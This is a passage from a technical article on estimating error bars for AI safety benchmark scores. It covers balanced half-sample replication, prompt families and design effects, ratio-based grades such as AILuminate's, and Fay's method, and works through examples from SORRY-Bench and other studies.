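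corrected ν = (Σ v_h)² / Σ (v_h² / (ν_h + 2)) − 2

With one degree of freedom per category, the corrected figure is three times the uncorrected figure, minus 2. In the example, this is 3 × 1.91 − 2 = 3.7, which is more than the three contrasts available. If the three contributions had been exactly equal, it would have been 7.

No true value can exceed the number of contrasts, so such results come from estimation noise. In von Davier's simulations, the correction works well on average. With two components of one degree of freedom each and equal true variances, the uncorrected formula averaged 1.41 and the corrected one 2.23, against a true value of 2. With four components, the averages were 2.20 and 4.60 against a true value of 4, and with 64 they were 22.7 and 66.2. But the corrected figure varied considerably between simulated data sets, with a standard deviation of 1.9 for four components.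 When von Davier gave 16 components unequal random weights, the corrected formula averaged 16.5, although the weights imply about 14.7.

For a benchmark with few categories, an evaluator should therefore cap the corrected figure at the number of contrasts. The example's interval stays at ±5.9 points because it was already calculated with three degrees of freedom. The stratified binomial formula gives ±3.5 points from the same 300 labels, and most of the difference comes from reducing the labels to three contrasts.

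Even three degrees of freedom may be too many. An evaluator can estimate each category's contribution to the variance from its observed rate, as W_h² p_h(1 − p_h)/(n_h − 1), which is much more stable than a squared contrast. Putting these estimates into the original formula gives 2.1 degrees of freedom, which widens the interval from halves to more than seven points either way.

Changing the category weights can reduce the degrees of freedom even more. In the earlier example of a company that put half the weight on one AILuminate category, that category supplies about 98% of the variance. With two halves per category, the company then has about one degree of freedom instead of 12, and the multiplier is about 12. Using pairs would still give it more than 200 degrees of freedom, because the dominant category alone contains 500 pairs.

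### Error bars for one category

Developers often want to know how a model does on one hazard, but a single division into halves is almost useless for putting an error bar on that score. It gives only one contrast, with one degree of freedom, so the t multiplier is 12.7. In the SORRY-Bench category with three harmful responses out of ten, the standard error is 10 or 30 points, depending on the division, so the interval would be at least ±127 points, wider than the entire 0–100% scale.

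Large categories have the same problem. If 50 of 1,000 AILuminate responses are harmful, the binomial formula gives 5% ± 1.4 points. A random division into halves has about an 11% chance of putting exactly 25 harmful responses in each half, which would make the estimated standard error zero. When the halves differ by a typical amount, the multiplier of 12.7 produces an interval of nearly ±9 points.

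A single category of independent prompts has no strata left to account for, so a binomial interval is the natural choice. For a score of three out of ten, the Wilson interval runs from 11% to 60%. Dividing the ten prompts into five pairs would also give a usable standard error, but it would have at most five degrees of freedom and no advantage over the binomial interval.

### Sharing columns between pairs

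Dividing categories into pairs requires a large Hadamard matrix. SORRY-Bench's 220 pairs fit into 224 half-samples, and AILuminate's 6,000 pairs fit into a Sylvester matrix of order 8,192. A laptop can recompute a weighted rate 8,192 times, but a public data file with that many sets of weights would be unwieldy. Ash reduces the number of half-samples as McCarthy's partially balanced sets do, by letting several variance strata share a column.

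The cross-terms between pairs that share a column don't cancel. If c_j is pair j's contribution to the deviation, the average squared deviation becomes

Σ (sum of the c_j that share a column)²

where the outer sum runs over columns. The surviving cross-terms are as likely to be positive as negative when the prompts are independent, and the estimate therefore stays unbiased. But each column now supplies only one contrast. If an evaluator squeezed SORRY-Bench's 220 pairs into 48 half-samples, at most 47 degrees of freedom would remain, barely more than the 44 from simple halves. Simple halves are in fact a case of column sharing, because giving all five pairs of a category the same column puts one prompt from each pair into each half.

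Balancing only on groups of strata does relatively more damage as the sample grows. Valliant's *Limitations of Balanced Half Sampling* shows that it makes the variance estimator inconsistent for two-stage cluster samples, so the estimate does not converge to the true variance as data are added. The number of columns also limits precision when prompts are independent. With 15 columns and normally distributed data, the standard error has a typical relative error of at least about 18%, whether each column covers ten pairs or ten thousand.

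An evaluator who has to share columns can limit the loss by choosing which strata to combine. Lee (1973), in *Using Partially Balanced Designs for the Half Sample Replication Method of Variance*, proposed a way of arranging the strata that is more efficient than an earlier one for some statistics. For independent contrasts, the best arrangement gives every column about the same total variance. In a safety benchmark, this means spreading the pairs from heavily weighted or high-rate categories over many columns. If the evaluator needs only a weighted rate, it is simpler to skip the matrix and add up the squared contrasts.

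### Odd numbers of prompts

SORRY-Bench and AILuminate have an even number of prompts in every category, but a category is left with an odd number if an evaluator drops one ambiguous prompt or the judge fails to label one response. A category of nine prompts, for example, divides into halves of four and five. If the software doubles the weights of the prompts it keeps, the half with four counts as eight prompts and the half with five counts as ten, when the category should count as nine. The half-sample score then changes even if both halves have the same rate.

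In *Bias Correction in the Balanced-half-sample Method if the Number of Sampled Units*, Slootbeek (1998) derives the resulting bias for weighted averages. Each category with an odd number of prompts adds W_h² P_h² / n_h² to the expected variance estimate, where P_h is the category's true rate. As a fraction of the category's real variance, this bias is P_h / [n_h(1 − P_h)]. For nine prompts, it is about 1% at a rate of 10%, 11% at a rate of 50%, and 100% at a rate of 90%.

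Slootbeek's example has seven strata, most with averages several times their standard deviations, which makes the bias much worse. The bias was 3.05 times the true variance with three units per stratum and still 0.61 times with 15. A sample of 42 units, divided roughly in proportion to stratum size, had odd counts in six of the seven strata and a bias of 2.25 times the variance. Moving one unit between two strata to make both counts even reduced the bias by about three quarters, and making all the counts even removed it.

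Slootbeek reduces the bias by subtracting a constant close to the stratum's average from every value before computing the variance. The constant has to come from outside the sample, for example from an earlier survey. If a model gives harmful responses 90% of the time, an evaluator can subtract 1 from every label, which is equivalent to measuring the share of harmless responses. The true variance stays the same, and in a category of nine prompts the bias falls from 100% of the variance to about 1%.

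For harmful-completion rates, an easier solution is to divide the number of harmful responses in each half by the number of prompts in that half. The half-sample score then doesn't depend on how many prompts the half contains. For halves of four and five, the variance estimate is on average 2.5% too high whatever the rate, and the excess shrinks rapidly in larger categories. Valliant, Brick and Dever, in *Weight Adjustments for the Grouped Jackknife Variance Estimator*, found a similar pattern when they dropped groups of unequal size from a sample. The standard method could greatly overestimate the variance of a total but was approximately unbiased for a ratio.

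When a category has an odd number of prompts, pairing leaves one over. The evaluator can add it to a pair and divide the resulting three prompts into one and two, which makes the variance estimate about 8% too high for a category of nine. *Function on Scalar Regression with Complex Survey Designs* mentions two other options, combining similar strata or splitting a single unit, but neither suits prompts very well. Combining strata could pair a leftover prompt about fraud with one about self-harm. Their scores differ partly because the model handles the two hazards differently, so pairing them overstates the variance. Splitting fails because a single prompt with one label has no parts to divide.

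### Shuffling before dividing

The halves of a category must differ only by chance. Valliant and colleagues recommend putting the units of a stratum in random order before grouping them, since a method that always puts the smallest units together would bias the result. A benchmark file is rarely in random order. It may list all the prompts from one supplier first, or all the naive users before the knowledgeable ones.

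Suppose a developer splits an AILuminate category at the midpoint of such a file, with 500 naive prompts in one half and 500 knowledgeable ones in the other. If the model's rates are 2% and 6% (invented figures), the contrast between the halves will be about four points even without sampling error. The half-sample standard error for the category would typically be about 2.1 points, compared with 0.6 from the binomial formula. Adding prompts would not reduce the half-sample standard error much, because the difference between the personas would remain.

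Pairing neighbours in a sorted file has the opposite effect. Each pair then contains two prompts with the same persona or supplier, so the variance estimate leaves out most of the variation between these groups. Ash pairs neighbours on purpose, for surveys that select names at a fixed interval from a sorted list. Such a sample always has nearly the same mix, so the variation between distant parts of the list doesn't belong in the error bar. If a benchmark's design fixes the number of prompts for each persona and supplier, a safety evaluator can likewise pair similar prompts, choosing the pairs at random within each combination of hazard, persona and supplier. If the mix could have turned out differently, the pairs should be random within the whole hazard category.

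Neighbouring prompts may also be variants of one seed prompt, and a model that fails on one variant will often fail on the next. Putting variants in opposite halves makes the contrast between the halves too small, and shuffling prompts individually can still separate them this way.

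## Keeping related prompts in the same half

Separating variants of the same prompt can greatly change the estimated standard error. Suppose a hazard category has four seed prompts in ten versions each, 40 prompts in all. The model responds harmfully to every version of one seed and none of the others, so the category's rate is 25%. If an evaluator puts five versions of every seed in each half, both halves score 25%, and the estimated standard error is zero. If the evaluator keeps each seed's versions together, with two seeds per half, one half scores 50% and the other 0%, and the estimated standard error is 25 points.

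The larger figure is correct because the ten versions of a seed act like a single prompt here. An evaluator who adds versions of a seed learns more about how the model handles that seed, but nothing about how it would have handled a different one. The stratified formula for four independent prompts, one of them harmful, also gives 25 points. Applying that formula to all 40 labels gives 6.9 points, and shuffling the prompts individually before halving them gives about the same on average.

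The sampling unit, the smallest thing drawn independently, is a seed prompt together with all the prompts made from it. The whole family goes into one half, whether its members are paraphrases, translations or different fillings of one template. The evaluator can shuffle and divide families the same way as single prompts, and the degrees of freedom then depend on the number of families.

### How much variants resemble each other

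For *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent 370 harmful requests to five models in five forms: the English original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of both languages and an indirect question. Depending on the model, 12% to 28% of the requests drew a harmful response in at least one form. If the forms had failed independently, the range would have been 26% to 58%, so the same requests tend to fail in several forms. The forms are not interchangeable, though, because 5% to 13% of the requests drew a safe response in the original form and a harmful one in another. Three of the four rewrites went through the same Chinese translation software, which may explain part of the similarity.

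The usual measure of this similarity is the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the correlation between the labels of two prompts from the same family. It is 0 if family members are no more alike than other prompts and 1 if they always get the same label. If we assume that each request has its own failure rate and that these rates follow a beta distribution, Zhou's published figures imply a ρ of roughly 0.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.6 for GPT-4o-mini. Differences between the four types of harm in the data account for some of this correlation.

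### The design effect

For families of m prompts each, the variance of the average is larger than for independent prompts by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The variance of an average of n labels is the sum of the covariances between all pairs of labels, including each label with itself, divided by n². Each label has variance σ² and covariance ρσ² with each of the m − 1 labels related to it, so it contributes σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ] to the sum. Adding these contributions over all n labels and dividing by n² gives σ²/n times the design effect.

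In SORRY-Bench, each base prompt and its 20 rewrites form a family of 21. If the correlation ρ between scores in the same family is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 20 × 0.5 = 11, and the standard error is 3.3 times as large as for independent prompts. If an evaluator shuffles the prompts individually, the half-sample variance estimate is on average between 11 and 12 times too small. If the evaluator divides every family as evenly as possible between the halves, the estimate is about 21 times too small.

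The earlier invented model, with a rate of 10% in half of the SORRY-Bench categories and 70% in the other half, had a standard error of 1.9 points on the 440 base prompts. If the category rates are the same when all 9,240 prompts are pooled, the stratified formula gives 0.4 points when it ignores the families, but the correct figure is 1.3. Dividing 9,240 by the design effect gives an effective sample size of 840, so the 8,800 rewrites add about as much precision as 400 new base prompts. More rewrites would hardly help, because the effective sample size can never exceed 880, the number of base prompts divided by ρ.

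Xie and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting a separate rate for each type of rewrite, so each seed appears only once in any rate. The rates vary widely between types. GPT-4o fulfilled 30% of the base prompts, 95% of those rewritten with a persuasion technique called misrepresentation, and none of those written in Atbash, a simple cipher. These differences don't widen the error bar of a pooled score, because every family contains the same 21 versions, but they make the pooled score depend heavily on which types of rewrite the benchmark includes.

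Even a weak correlation matters in large families. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) shows that with 25 prompts per family and a ρ of 0.1, the effective sample size is only 29% of the number of prompts. Kaur uses the average family size for m, which understates the design effect when sizes vary. The exact formula replaces m with Σ m_f²/n, where m_f is the size of family f. If half the families have one prompt and half have 19, the average size is 10. With a ρ of 0.1, Kaur's version then gives a design effect of 1.9, but the exact value is 2.7. Half-samples don't need the formula because they use the actual families, whatever their sizes.

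Kaur recommends publishing ρ and the effective sample size with every safety result, but warns against using the effective size in an exact binomial interval. Such an interval requires a whole number of independent trials, and 29% of a benchmark's prompts only approximates that number.

### Counting seeds in AILuminate

The makers of AILuminate list inflated prompt counts among the ways a benchmark can mislead its users. A questionnaire in an appendix to Ghosh and colleagues' paper describes two forms of this inflation, which it calls bulking. A supplier can combine every prompt with every adversarial tactic on a list, or make small changes to root prompts. In both cases, one suggested remedy is to report the sample size as the number of root prompts and templates.

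The benchmark's published size is 12,000 prompts. Suppliers who wrote variants of a seed had to avoid near-copies and submit their templates with an explanation, so MLCommons should be able to group many prompts into families. As an invented example, if each category had 200 seeds with five variants each and ρ were 0.3, the design effect would be 2.2 and the standard error would be about 1.5 times the usual one.

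Related prompts can also span categories, because a supplier can apply the same jailbreak template in all 12. If the templates are a fixed list and the score refers only to that list, the templates need no special treatment. If they are a sample of what attackers might use, a model's weakness to one template raises its failure rates in every category. Balanced half-samples would cancel the resulting covariance between categories and make the error bar too small. The evaluator should instead keep each template's prompts together across all categories and recompute the whole score from half of the templates. If a benchmark samples both seeds and templates, neither way of dividing the prompts captures all of the variation.

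### Miller's clustered standard errors

An evaluator can also allow for families with a formula. Miller recommends the following for a plain average:

clustered variance = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

SE is the ordinary standard error, s_i and s_j are the scores of two different questions from the same family, and s̄ is the overall average. The sum runs over all such pairs, counting each pair in both orders. If scores on related questions tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the variance grows.

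Miller applied the formula to Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each text, and MGSM has the same mathematics problems in many languages. The last column shows the ρ that would produce the measured ratio if all families were the same size.

| Benchmark | Questions | Families | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
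| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 0.09 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 0.28 |

All three are capability benchmarks, which test a skill and contain no harmful requests. MGSM is the most like a safety benchmark with translated prompts. If such a benchmark had MGSM's ρ of 0.28, families of 21 prompts would give a design effect of 6.6 and a standard error 2.6 times the usual one.

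Miller's formula measures every score from the overall average, so it overstates the standard error of a stratified benchmark when the categories have different rates. All members of a family belong to one category, so in a category with a high rate they tend to lie above the average together. The formula counts this as variation between families, even though the benchmark fixes the number of families in each category. For the invented SORRY-Bench model, it would give a standard error of 2.0 points, about half again as large as the correct 1.3. When prompts were not grouped into families, ignoring the categories widened the interval by only a fifth.

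The correction is to measure each family from its own category's rate. If category h has F_h families of equal size, and family f has the rate y_hf, then

stratified clustered variance = Σ W_h² Σ (y_hf − p_h)² / [F_h(F_h − 1)]

where the inner sum runs over the families in category h. Half-samples of whole families estimate the same quantity.

Safety researchers already keep families of related prompts together in other ways. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), which tests image generators, has 10,709 culture-specific prompts made from 1,452 harmful ideas, and its main significance test uses the averages of 1,410 groups of related prompts. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) and *Beyond Detection* (2026) use a bootstrap that resamples whole families. *How I Aligned Your Model* tests models in many languages, and its intervals are much wider for English alone, where the results rest on at most 200 seeds.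 *Beyond Detection* has only 20 families of social-engineering scenarios, and it cautions that its intervals describe variation among those scenarios and don't guarantee anything about real use.

### What happens with few sources

Qiu directly measured the effect of using fewer families, again on capability benchmarks. GSM-Symbolic contains school mathematics problems made from templates by changing names and numbers. Qiu took one small mathematics model's answers and repeatedly drew 100 problems from different numbers of templates, keeping the mix of difficulty levels the same. The table shows how much the score varied between draws and how often two kinds of 95% interval contained the score for the full pool.

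| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, bootstrap of whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

The ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide throughout, while the true spread more than tripled. Differences between templates accounted for roughly three quarters of the variation in the model's success rates, so extra problems from the same template added little information.

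Resampling templates helped a great deal but still fell short with ten templates, which were divided among three difficulty levels, leaving three or four in each. A bootstrap that redraws F families within a category produces on average only (F − 1)/F of the true variance, which is a third too low when F is 3. Half-samples of whole families don't have this downward bias, and the t distribution widens their intervals further. They would probably have done better than 0.85, although Qiu did not test them.

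Qiu estimated a ρ of 0.74 from 15 other questions. With that value, the design effect predicts that the standard deviation for ten templates should be 2.8 times that for 100, but the measured ratio was 3.52. The draws of 100 templates used a large share of the available pool, which made their scores unusually stable. After Qiu accounted for this, the predicted ratio was 3.49.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. Qiu used the published results of 129 AI systems and drew 40 tasks at a time. The standard deviation was 7.1 points with 40 random tasks and 9.0 with 20 tasks from each of two repositories. The median ρ was only about 0.03, and much of that came from differences in difficulty.

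With 40 tasks from a single repository, the ordinary interval still covered the true score 83% of the time. A bootstrap of whole repositories never covered it, because redrawing one repository always returns the same tasks. With two repositories, the bootstrap's coverage was 53%. When there are very few families, correcting for them within the sample can therefore be worse than ignoring them.

Qiu also warns against taking a good fit of the formula as evidence that questions are related. The formula fits the earlier MATH-500 experiment, in which coverage fell to 58% because the mix of subjects and difficulty levels changed from draw to draw, not because questions shared sources. With each combination of subject and difficulty treated as a family, the formula predicted a standard deviation 3.1 times the baseline, close to the measured 2.9. Widening the intervals accordingly raised coverage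 to 95%. In a safety benchmark, the evaluator should fix the hazard categories first and then estimate ρ within them.

Families of related prompts can be larger than they look. GSM-Symbolic's 250 templates come from 100 original questions, many of which appear at all three difficulty levels. When Qiu first split the templates into pilot and test sets within each level, between 28 and 37 original questions ended up in both sets. A safety evaluator should trace each prompt back to its earliest seed before dividing the benchmark.

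### Categories with one or two families

Two families in a category are enough for half-samples, because one can go into each half. A category with one family can't be divided without separating related prompts, and we can't calculate from its labels how the result would differ with another family.

One option is to limit the claim to prompts from the benchmark's existing suppliers. AILuminate has three main suppliers, each with a fixed share of every category, so under this narrower claim they are effectively strata and need no further correction. If the score is instead meant to cover prompts that any competent supplier might have written, the prompts form three families, one per supplier, and each family spans the whole benchmark. An error bar would then have only two degrees of freedom, despite the 12,000 prompts.

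Another option is to estimate ρ from other data. Qiu recommends using earlier systems' results on the same benchmark, or a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources. The evaluator then multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). This raised coverage to between 0.93 and 0.98 for the concentrated GSM-Symbolic draws, and to 0.94 or 0.95 on SWE-bench, even with a single repository. For SWE-bench, three earlier systems predicted the spread almost as well as ten.

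A borrowed ρ can be wrong for a particular model. Among the SWE-bench systems, ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073, leaving out the most extreme tenth. The correction also worked less well when Qiu counted a mathematics problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, with coverage of only 0.76 for ten templates. Some safety evaluators similarly count a prompt as a failure if any of several attempts draws a harmful response, so the correction may not be enough for them.

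### Finding families without labels

Many benchmarks don't record which prompts share a seed. An evaluator can look for families with an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. *Intent Laundering* (2026) used pairwise similarity to look for duplicates in AdvBench and HarmBench, two popular sets of harmful requests. Over 45% of AdvBench's 520 prompts were nearly identical to another at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of mathematics problems. HarmBench had far less duplication, 16% at the lower threshold.

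The number of families depends heavily on the threshold. A strict threshold separates some true variants and makes the error bar too narrow. If the threshold is loose, prompts that merely share a topic are grouped together, and the error bar becomes too wide if the topic mix could not have varied as much as the grouping implies. In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025), embeddings of safety prompts formed six groups that matched types of harm. Grouping a whole benchmark this way could reproduce its hazard categories, so the evaluator should look for families within each category.

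In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) avoid choosing a single threshold by trying many numbers of clusters. For each number, they group the prompts by similarity and assume that all prompts in a cluster have the same failure rate. Groupings that fit the model's responses better get more weight, and the final score is the average of the cluster rates.

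The clustering method was tested on four sets of 36 to 64 adversarial prompts, with two small language models and 25 responses per prompt. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The clusters broadly agreed with groups that people had labelled by hand.

The scores and intervals need more caution than the clusters. A cluster of 20 near-copies counts as much as a single unusual prompt, which changes what the score measures. On prompts that ask for terminal control codes, one model's failure rate fell from 31% to 26%. Its interval also narrowed, from 22–40% to 24–28%, although the method found fewer independent samples. The narrow interval describes the average over the clusters already in the test and does not account for other clusters the test might have contained.

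An evaluator can still use such clusters as families and keep the benchmark's original weights. Since no threshold is clearly correct, it makes sense to publish the half-sample error bar for both a strict and a loose grouping.

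## Ratios, model comparisons and other scores that are not averages

For a weighted average, half-samples give the same variance as a one-line formula. Many safety results take other forms. AILuminate's grades depend on the ratio of one system's rate to another's, developers want to know whether a new model is safer than the old one, and some users care most about a model's worst category. The half-sample procedure is the same for all of these, except that the evaluator computes the new score on each half-sample instead of the weighted rate.

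### AILuminate's relative score

In version 1.0 of AILuminate, Ghosh and colleagues divide a system's percentage of unsafe responses by that of a reference system. The grade follows from this relative ratio or, for Excellent, from the percentage itself:

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% unsafe responses |
| Very Good | Ratio of 0.5 or less |
| Good | Ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 |
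| Fair | Ratio of at least 1.5 but below 3 |
| Poor | Ratio of 3 or more |

The overall grade and the grade for each hazard follow the same rules. The reference comes from what MLCommons calls accessible systems, which have fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. MLCommons sets the reference to the higher of the violation rates of the two best-scoring accessible systems, so that at least two accessible systems earn a Good or better.

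To see how an error bar for the ratio works, suppose that a reference system answers the same 300 prompts as the system in the three-category example. It gives 8 and 6 harmful responses in the two halves of category 1, 12 and 8 in category 2, and 2 and 4 in category 3. Its weighted rate is 14.2%, against 9.3% for the tested system, and the ratio is 0.655. McCarthy's four half-samples give:

| Half-sample | Tested system | Reference | Ratio | Difference (points) |
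|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (+ + +) | 11.4% | 16.0% | 0.713 | −4.6 |
| 2 (+ − −) | 9.2% | 14.4% | 0.639 | −5.2 |
| 3 (− − +) | 6.4% | 11.6% | 0.552 | −5.2 |
| 4 (− + −) | 10.2% | 14.8% | 0.689 | −4.6 |
| Full sample | 9.3% | 14.2% | 0.655 | −4.9 |

The ratios deviate from 0.655 by 0.058, −0.016, −0.103 and 0.034. The average squared deviation is 0.00385, and the standard error is 0.062. With three degrees of freedom, the 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.85. The system's grade is Good, but the interval includes the 0.5 boundary, so the data don't rule out a grade of Very Good.

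Analysts often work with the logarithm of a ratio because a ratio can't fall below zero. The evaluator only has to take the logarithm of each half-sample ratio and repeat the calculation. Converted back to a ratio, the interval is 0.48 to 0.90, which leads to the same conclusion about the grade.

### Linearization

The standard alternative is linearization, also called the Taylor or delta method, which replaces the ratio with a straight-line approximation. Let p be the tested system's rate, q the reference's rate and r = p/q. If p changes by a small amount Δp and q by Δq, the ratio changes by about

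(Δp − r Δq) / q

The evaluator applies this to each category's contribution. Half the weighted contrast is 1.0, 1.5 and −0.4 points for the tested system and 1.0, 1.2 and −0.4 points for the reference. Subtracting 0.655 times the reference's values from the tested system's values leaves 0.35, 0.71 and −0.14. The square root of the sum of their squares is 0.805, and dividing that by 14.2 gives a standard error of 0.057.

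The half-sample figure is slightly larger because the half-samples change the rates by up to 2.9 points, which is enough for the ratio's curvature to affect the result. For the same reason, the result now depends on which half of a category comes first, so the SAS warning about sorting the data applies here. Swapping the two halves of any one category replaces the four half-samples with their complements and changes the standard error to 0.055.

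An evaluator can remove this dependence by using both sets. One version takes the difference between each half-sample's result and its complement's, squares it and divides by four, which gives 0.058 in the example. *Variance Estimation in Sample Surveys* (Kovar, Ghangurde and colleagues, 1985) lists it among four variants. According to Kolenikov's lecture slides *Resampling Inference with Complex Survey Data*, the relative gap between this version and the linearization result shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the sample grows, compared with 1/√n for ordinary half-samples.

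All of these figures are far below the 0.150 that results from treating the two systems as independent. The systems answered the same prompts, and both did worse on the first half of category 2 than on the second. A hard set of prompts raises both rates, so much of the effect cancels in the ratio. A developer who treats the published reference score as fixed and divides only the tested system's error bar by it also misses this cancellation and gets 0.130.

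The reference is the higher of two rates, and taking a maximum complicates its error bar. If one of the two accessible systems has a clearly higher rate, it supplies the reference in every half-sample, and taking the maximum has no effect. If the two true rates are equal, chance determines which measured rate is higher. With independent, normally distributed errors, the higher measured rate then exceeds the common true rate by 0.56 standard errors on average. Half-samples that choose the higher rate again each time overstate the standard error of this maximum by about 13%.

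This hardly matters for AILuminate's overall grade. If both reference systems had a true rate of 5%, the reference score would be about 0.1 percentage points too high on average with 12,000 prompts. For a single hazard with 1,000 prompts, it would be about 0.4 percentage points too high, which would lower the tested system's ratio by roughly 7%. The effect is smaller if the two reference systems tend to fail on the same prompts.

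### Comparing two models on the same prompts

The difference between two models' scores is a weighted average, so it needs no linearization. For each prompt, the evaluator subtracts one model's label from the other's, which gives −1, 0 or 1, and then applies the stratified formula to these differences. Half-samples give a consistent answer as long as both models use the same halves. An evaluator who shuffles the prompts separately for each model loses most of the benefit of shared prompts.

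In the example, the tested system's rate is 4.9 points below the reference's. The half-sample differences in the table are all 0.3 points from this value, so the standard error is 0.3 points. Adding the two variances as if the systems were independent would give a standard error of 2.5 points.

But 0.3 is much too small. The two systems happen to have identical contrasts in categories 1 and 3, so the whole estimate depends on category 2. Even if every prompt that broke the tested system also broke the reference, which is the greatest overlap these counts allow, the stratified formula for the differences, applied to individual labels, gives 1.4 points. The same check on the ratio, by linearization from individual labels, gives at least 0.080, compared with 0.062 from half-samples.

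Three contrasts are again too few, but dividing each category into pairs of prompts would largely solve this. For a single difference, applying the stratified formula to the prompt-by-prompt differences is even simpler.

Replication helps when each model's score is itself complicated. Iparragirre, Lumley and Barrio (2026), in *Design-Based Inference for the AUC with Complex Survey Data*, compare two medical prediction models by the AUC, a measure of how reliably a model ranks people with a condition above people without it. They compute the difference between the two AUCs in every replicate and use the variation of these differences as the error bar, so they don't need to estimate the correlation between the models separately.

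Statistics Canada used the same idea for seasonally adjusted employment figures. Seasonal adjustment is a long procedure with no simple variance formula. According to Kovar and colleagues, statisticians can apply one half-sample matrix to the current survey and all the earlier ones, adjust each half-sample series, and measure how much the adjusted figures vary. A safety evaluator could do the same for a model's trend over several versions, provided each prompt stays in the same half across versions.

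### Fay's method

An ordinary half-sample gives half of the prompts no weight, so a ratio with a small denominator can become undefined. Suppose the reference had only three harmful responses, two in the first half of category 1 and one in the first half of category 2. Half-sample 3 uses the second half of both categories, so the reference's rate there is zero and the ratio is undefined.

By default, SAS drops such a half-sample and averages over the others. This breaks the balance, so the cross-terms no longer cancel. It also removes the half-sample in which the reference looked safest and the ratio would have been most extreme, so the error bar will often be too narrow.

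Robert Fay of the Census Bureau proposed keeping both halves and changing their weights less. According to SAS's *Fay's BRR Method*, the software multiplies one half's weights by a coefficient f and the other's by 2 − f. The default f = 0.5 gives multipliers of 0.5 and 1.5 instead of 0 and 2. In half-sample 3, the reference's rate would then fall to half its full value instead of zero, so the ratio would be defined.

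Smaller changes in the weights produce smaller deviations. For a weighted average, each deviation shrinks by the factor 1 − f, so the variance needs a correction:

variance = Σ (score_r − full score)² / [R (1 − f)²]

where score_r is the result from replicate r and R is the number of replicates. With f = 0.5 the squared deviations are a quarter of their usual size, and the correction multiplies them by four. An evaluator who forgets it reports half the correct standard error.

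The coefficient is also defined in two ways. Von Davier defines it as the size of the change to the weights, which is 1 − f in the notation here, so the two definitions give the same value only at 0.5. If a data file has weights multiplied by 0.7 and 1.3, and its documentation gives the coefficient as 0.3, a user who enters 0.3 in SAS gets a standard error less than half as large as it should be.

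In the ratio example, Fay's method with f = 0.5 gives 0.059, between the 0.062 from ordinary half-samples and the 0.057 from linearization. As f approaches 1, the weights change so little that the straight-line approximation is nearly exact, and the result approaches that of linearization. Paben states in *Comparison of Variance Estimation Methods for the National Compensation Survey*, a US Bureau of Labor Statistics study, that the variance of a ratio always falls as f rises. In the example this holds on average over the two complementary sets but not for the second set alone, where Fay's method gives 0.0556 and ordinary half-samples give 0.0554.

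Fay's method prevents empty denominators only if the full sample has at least one event to count, and it adds no information. If the reference gave only three harmful responses, every replicate would produce a ratio and the method would give an error bar. That error bar would not be trustworthy, because one more harmful response from the reference would lower the ratio by a quarter and one fewer would raise it by half.

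### Medians

Linearization doesn't work for medians because it requires a score that responds smoothly to small changes in the data. A median would be useless for harmful-or-harmless labels, but some evaluations use finer scales, such as a severity score from 0 to 100 or the number of attempts before a model complies.

A jackknife that drops one response at a time fails for medians. If 100 severity scores are sorted by size, dropping any of the lower 50 moves the median to the 51st score, and dropping any of the upper 50 moves it to the 50th. The jackknife's standard error therefore depends entirely on the gap between these two scores, which is mostly due to chance. Kovar and colleagues report that the method is inconsistent for medians even when observations are independent.

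Half-samples change the data much more than the jackknife does. The median of a random half of 100 scores typically lies about five places from the middle of the full list. Ordinary sampling error moves the median by the same amount, since the number of scores below the true median has a standard deviation of √100 / 2 = 5. The half-sample medians therefore have about the right spread, and Kolenikov lists medians and other quantiles as a case where half-samples work and the jackknife does not.

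Half-sample standard errors for a median can be unreliable in two cases. If a judge uses a scale with only five grades, most half-samples may return the same median and the standard error can be zero. If an evaluator applies Fay's method with f close to 1, the median moves by no more than a place or so in the sorted scores, as it does with the jackknife, and the standard error is unreliable for the same reason.

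### The worst category

Half-samples give less reliable error bars for the highest category rate. In the three-category example, category 2 has the highest rate, at 15%. The highest rate is 20% in half-samples 1 and 4 and 10% in the other two, so its standard error is 5 points. This is half of category 2's contrast and has only one degree of freedom, so the 95% interval would be ±64 points, even though the example uses 300 prompts. Dividing category 2 into pairs would fix this, as long as its rate is clearly the highest.

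When several categories are nearly tied, more data of the same kind don't solve the problem. The maximum of two numbers has a kink where they are equal. Raising either number from there raises the maximum, but lowering only one leaves it unchanged. Fang and Santos (2014) prove in *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions* that when estimates are normally distributed in large samples, the standard bootstrap is consistent only if the function has no such kink at the true values. *Valuing Winners* (2026) applies this to the larger of two averages in a randomized experiment, where the bootstrap works if the true averages differ but fails if they are equal.

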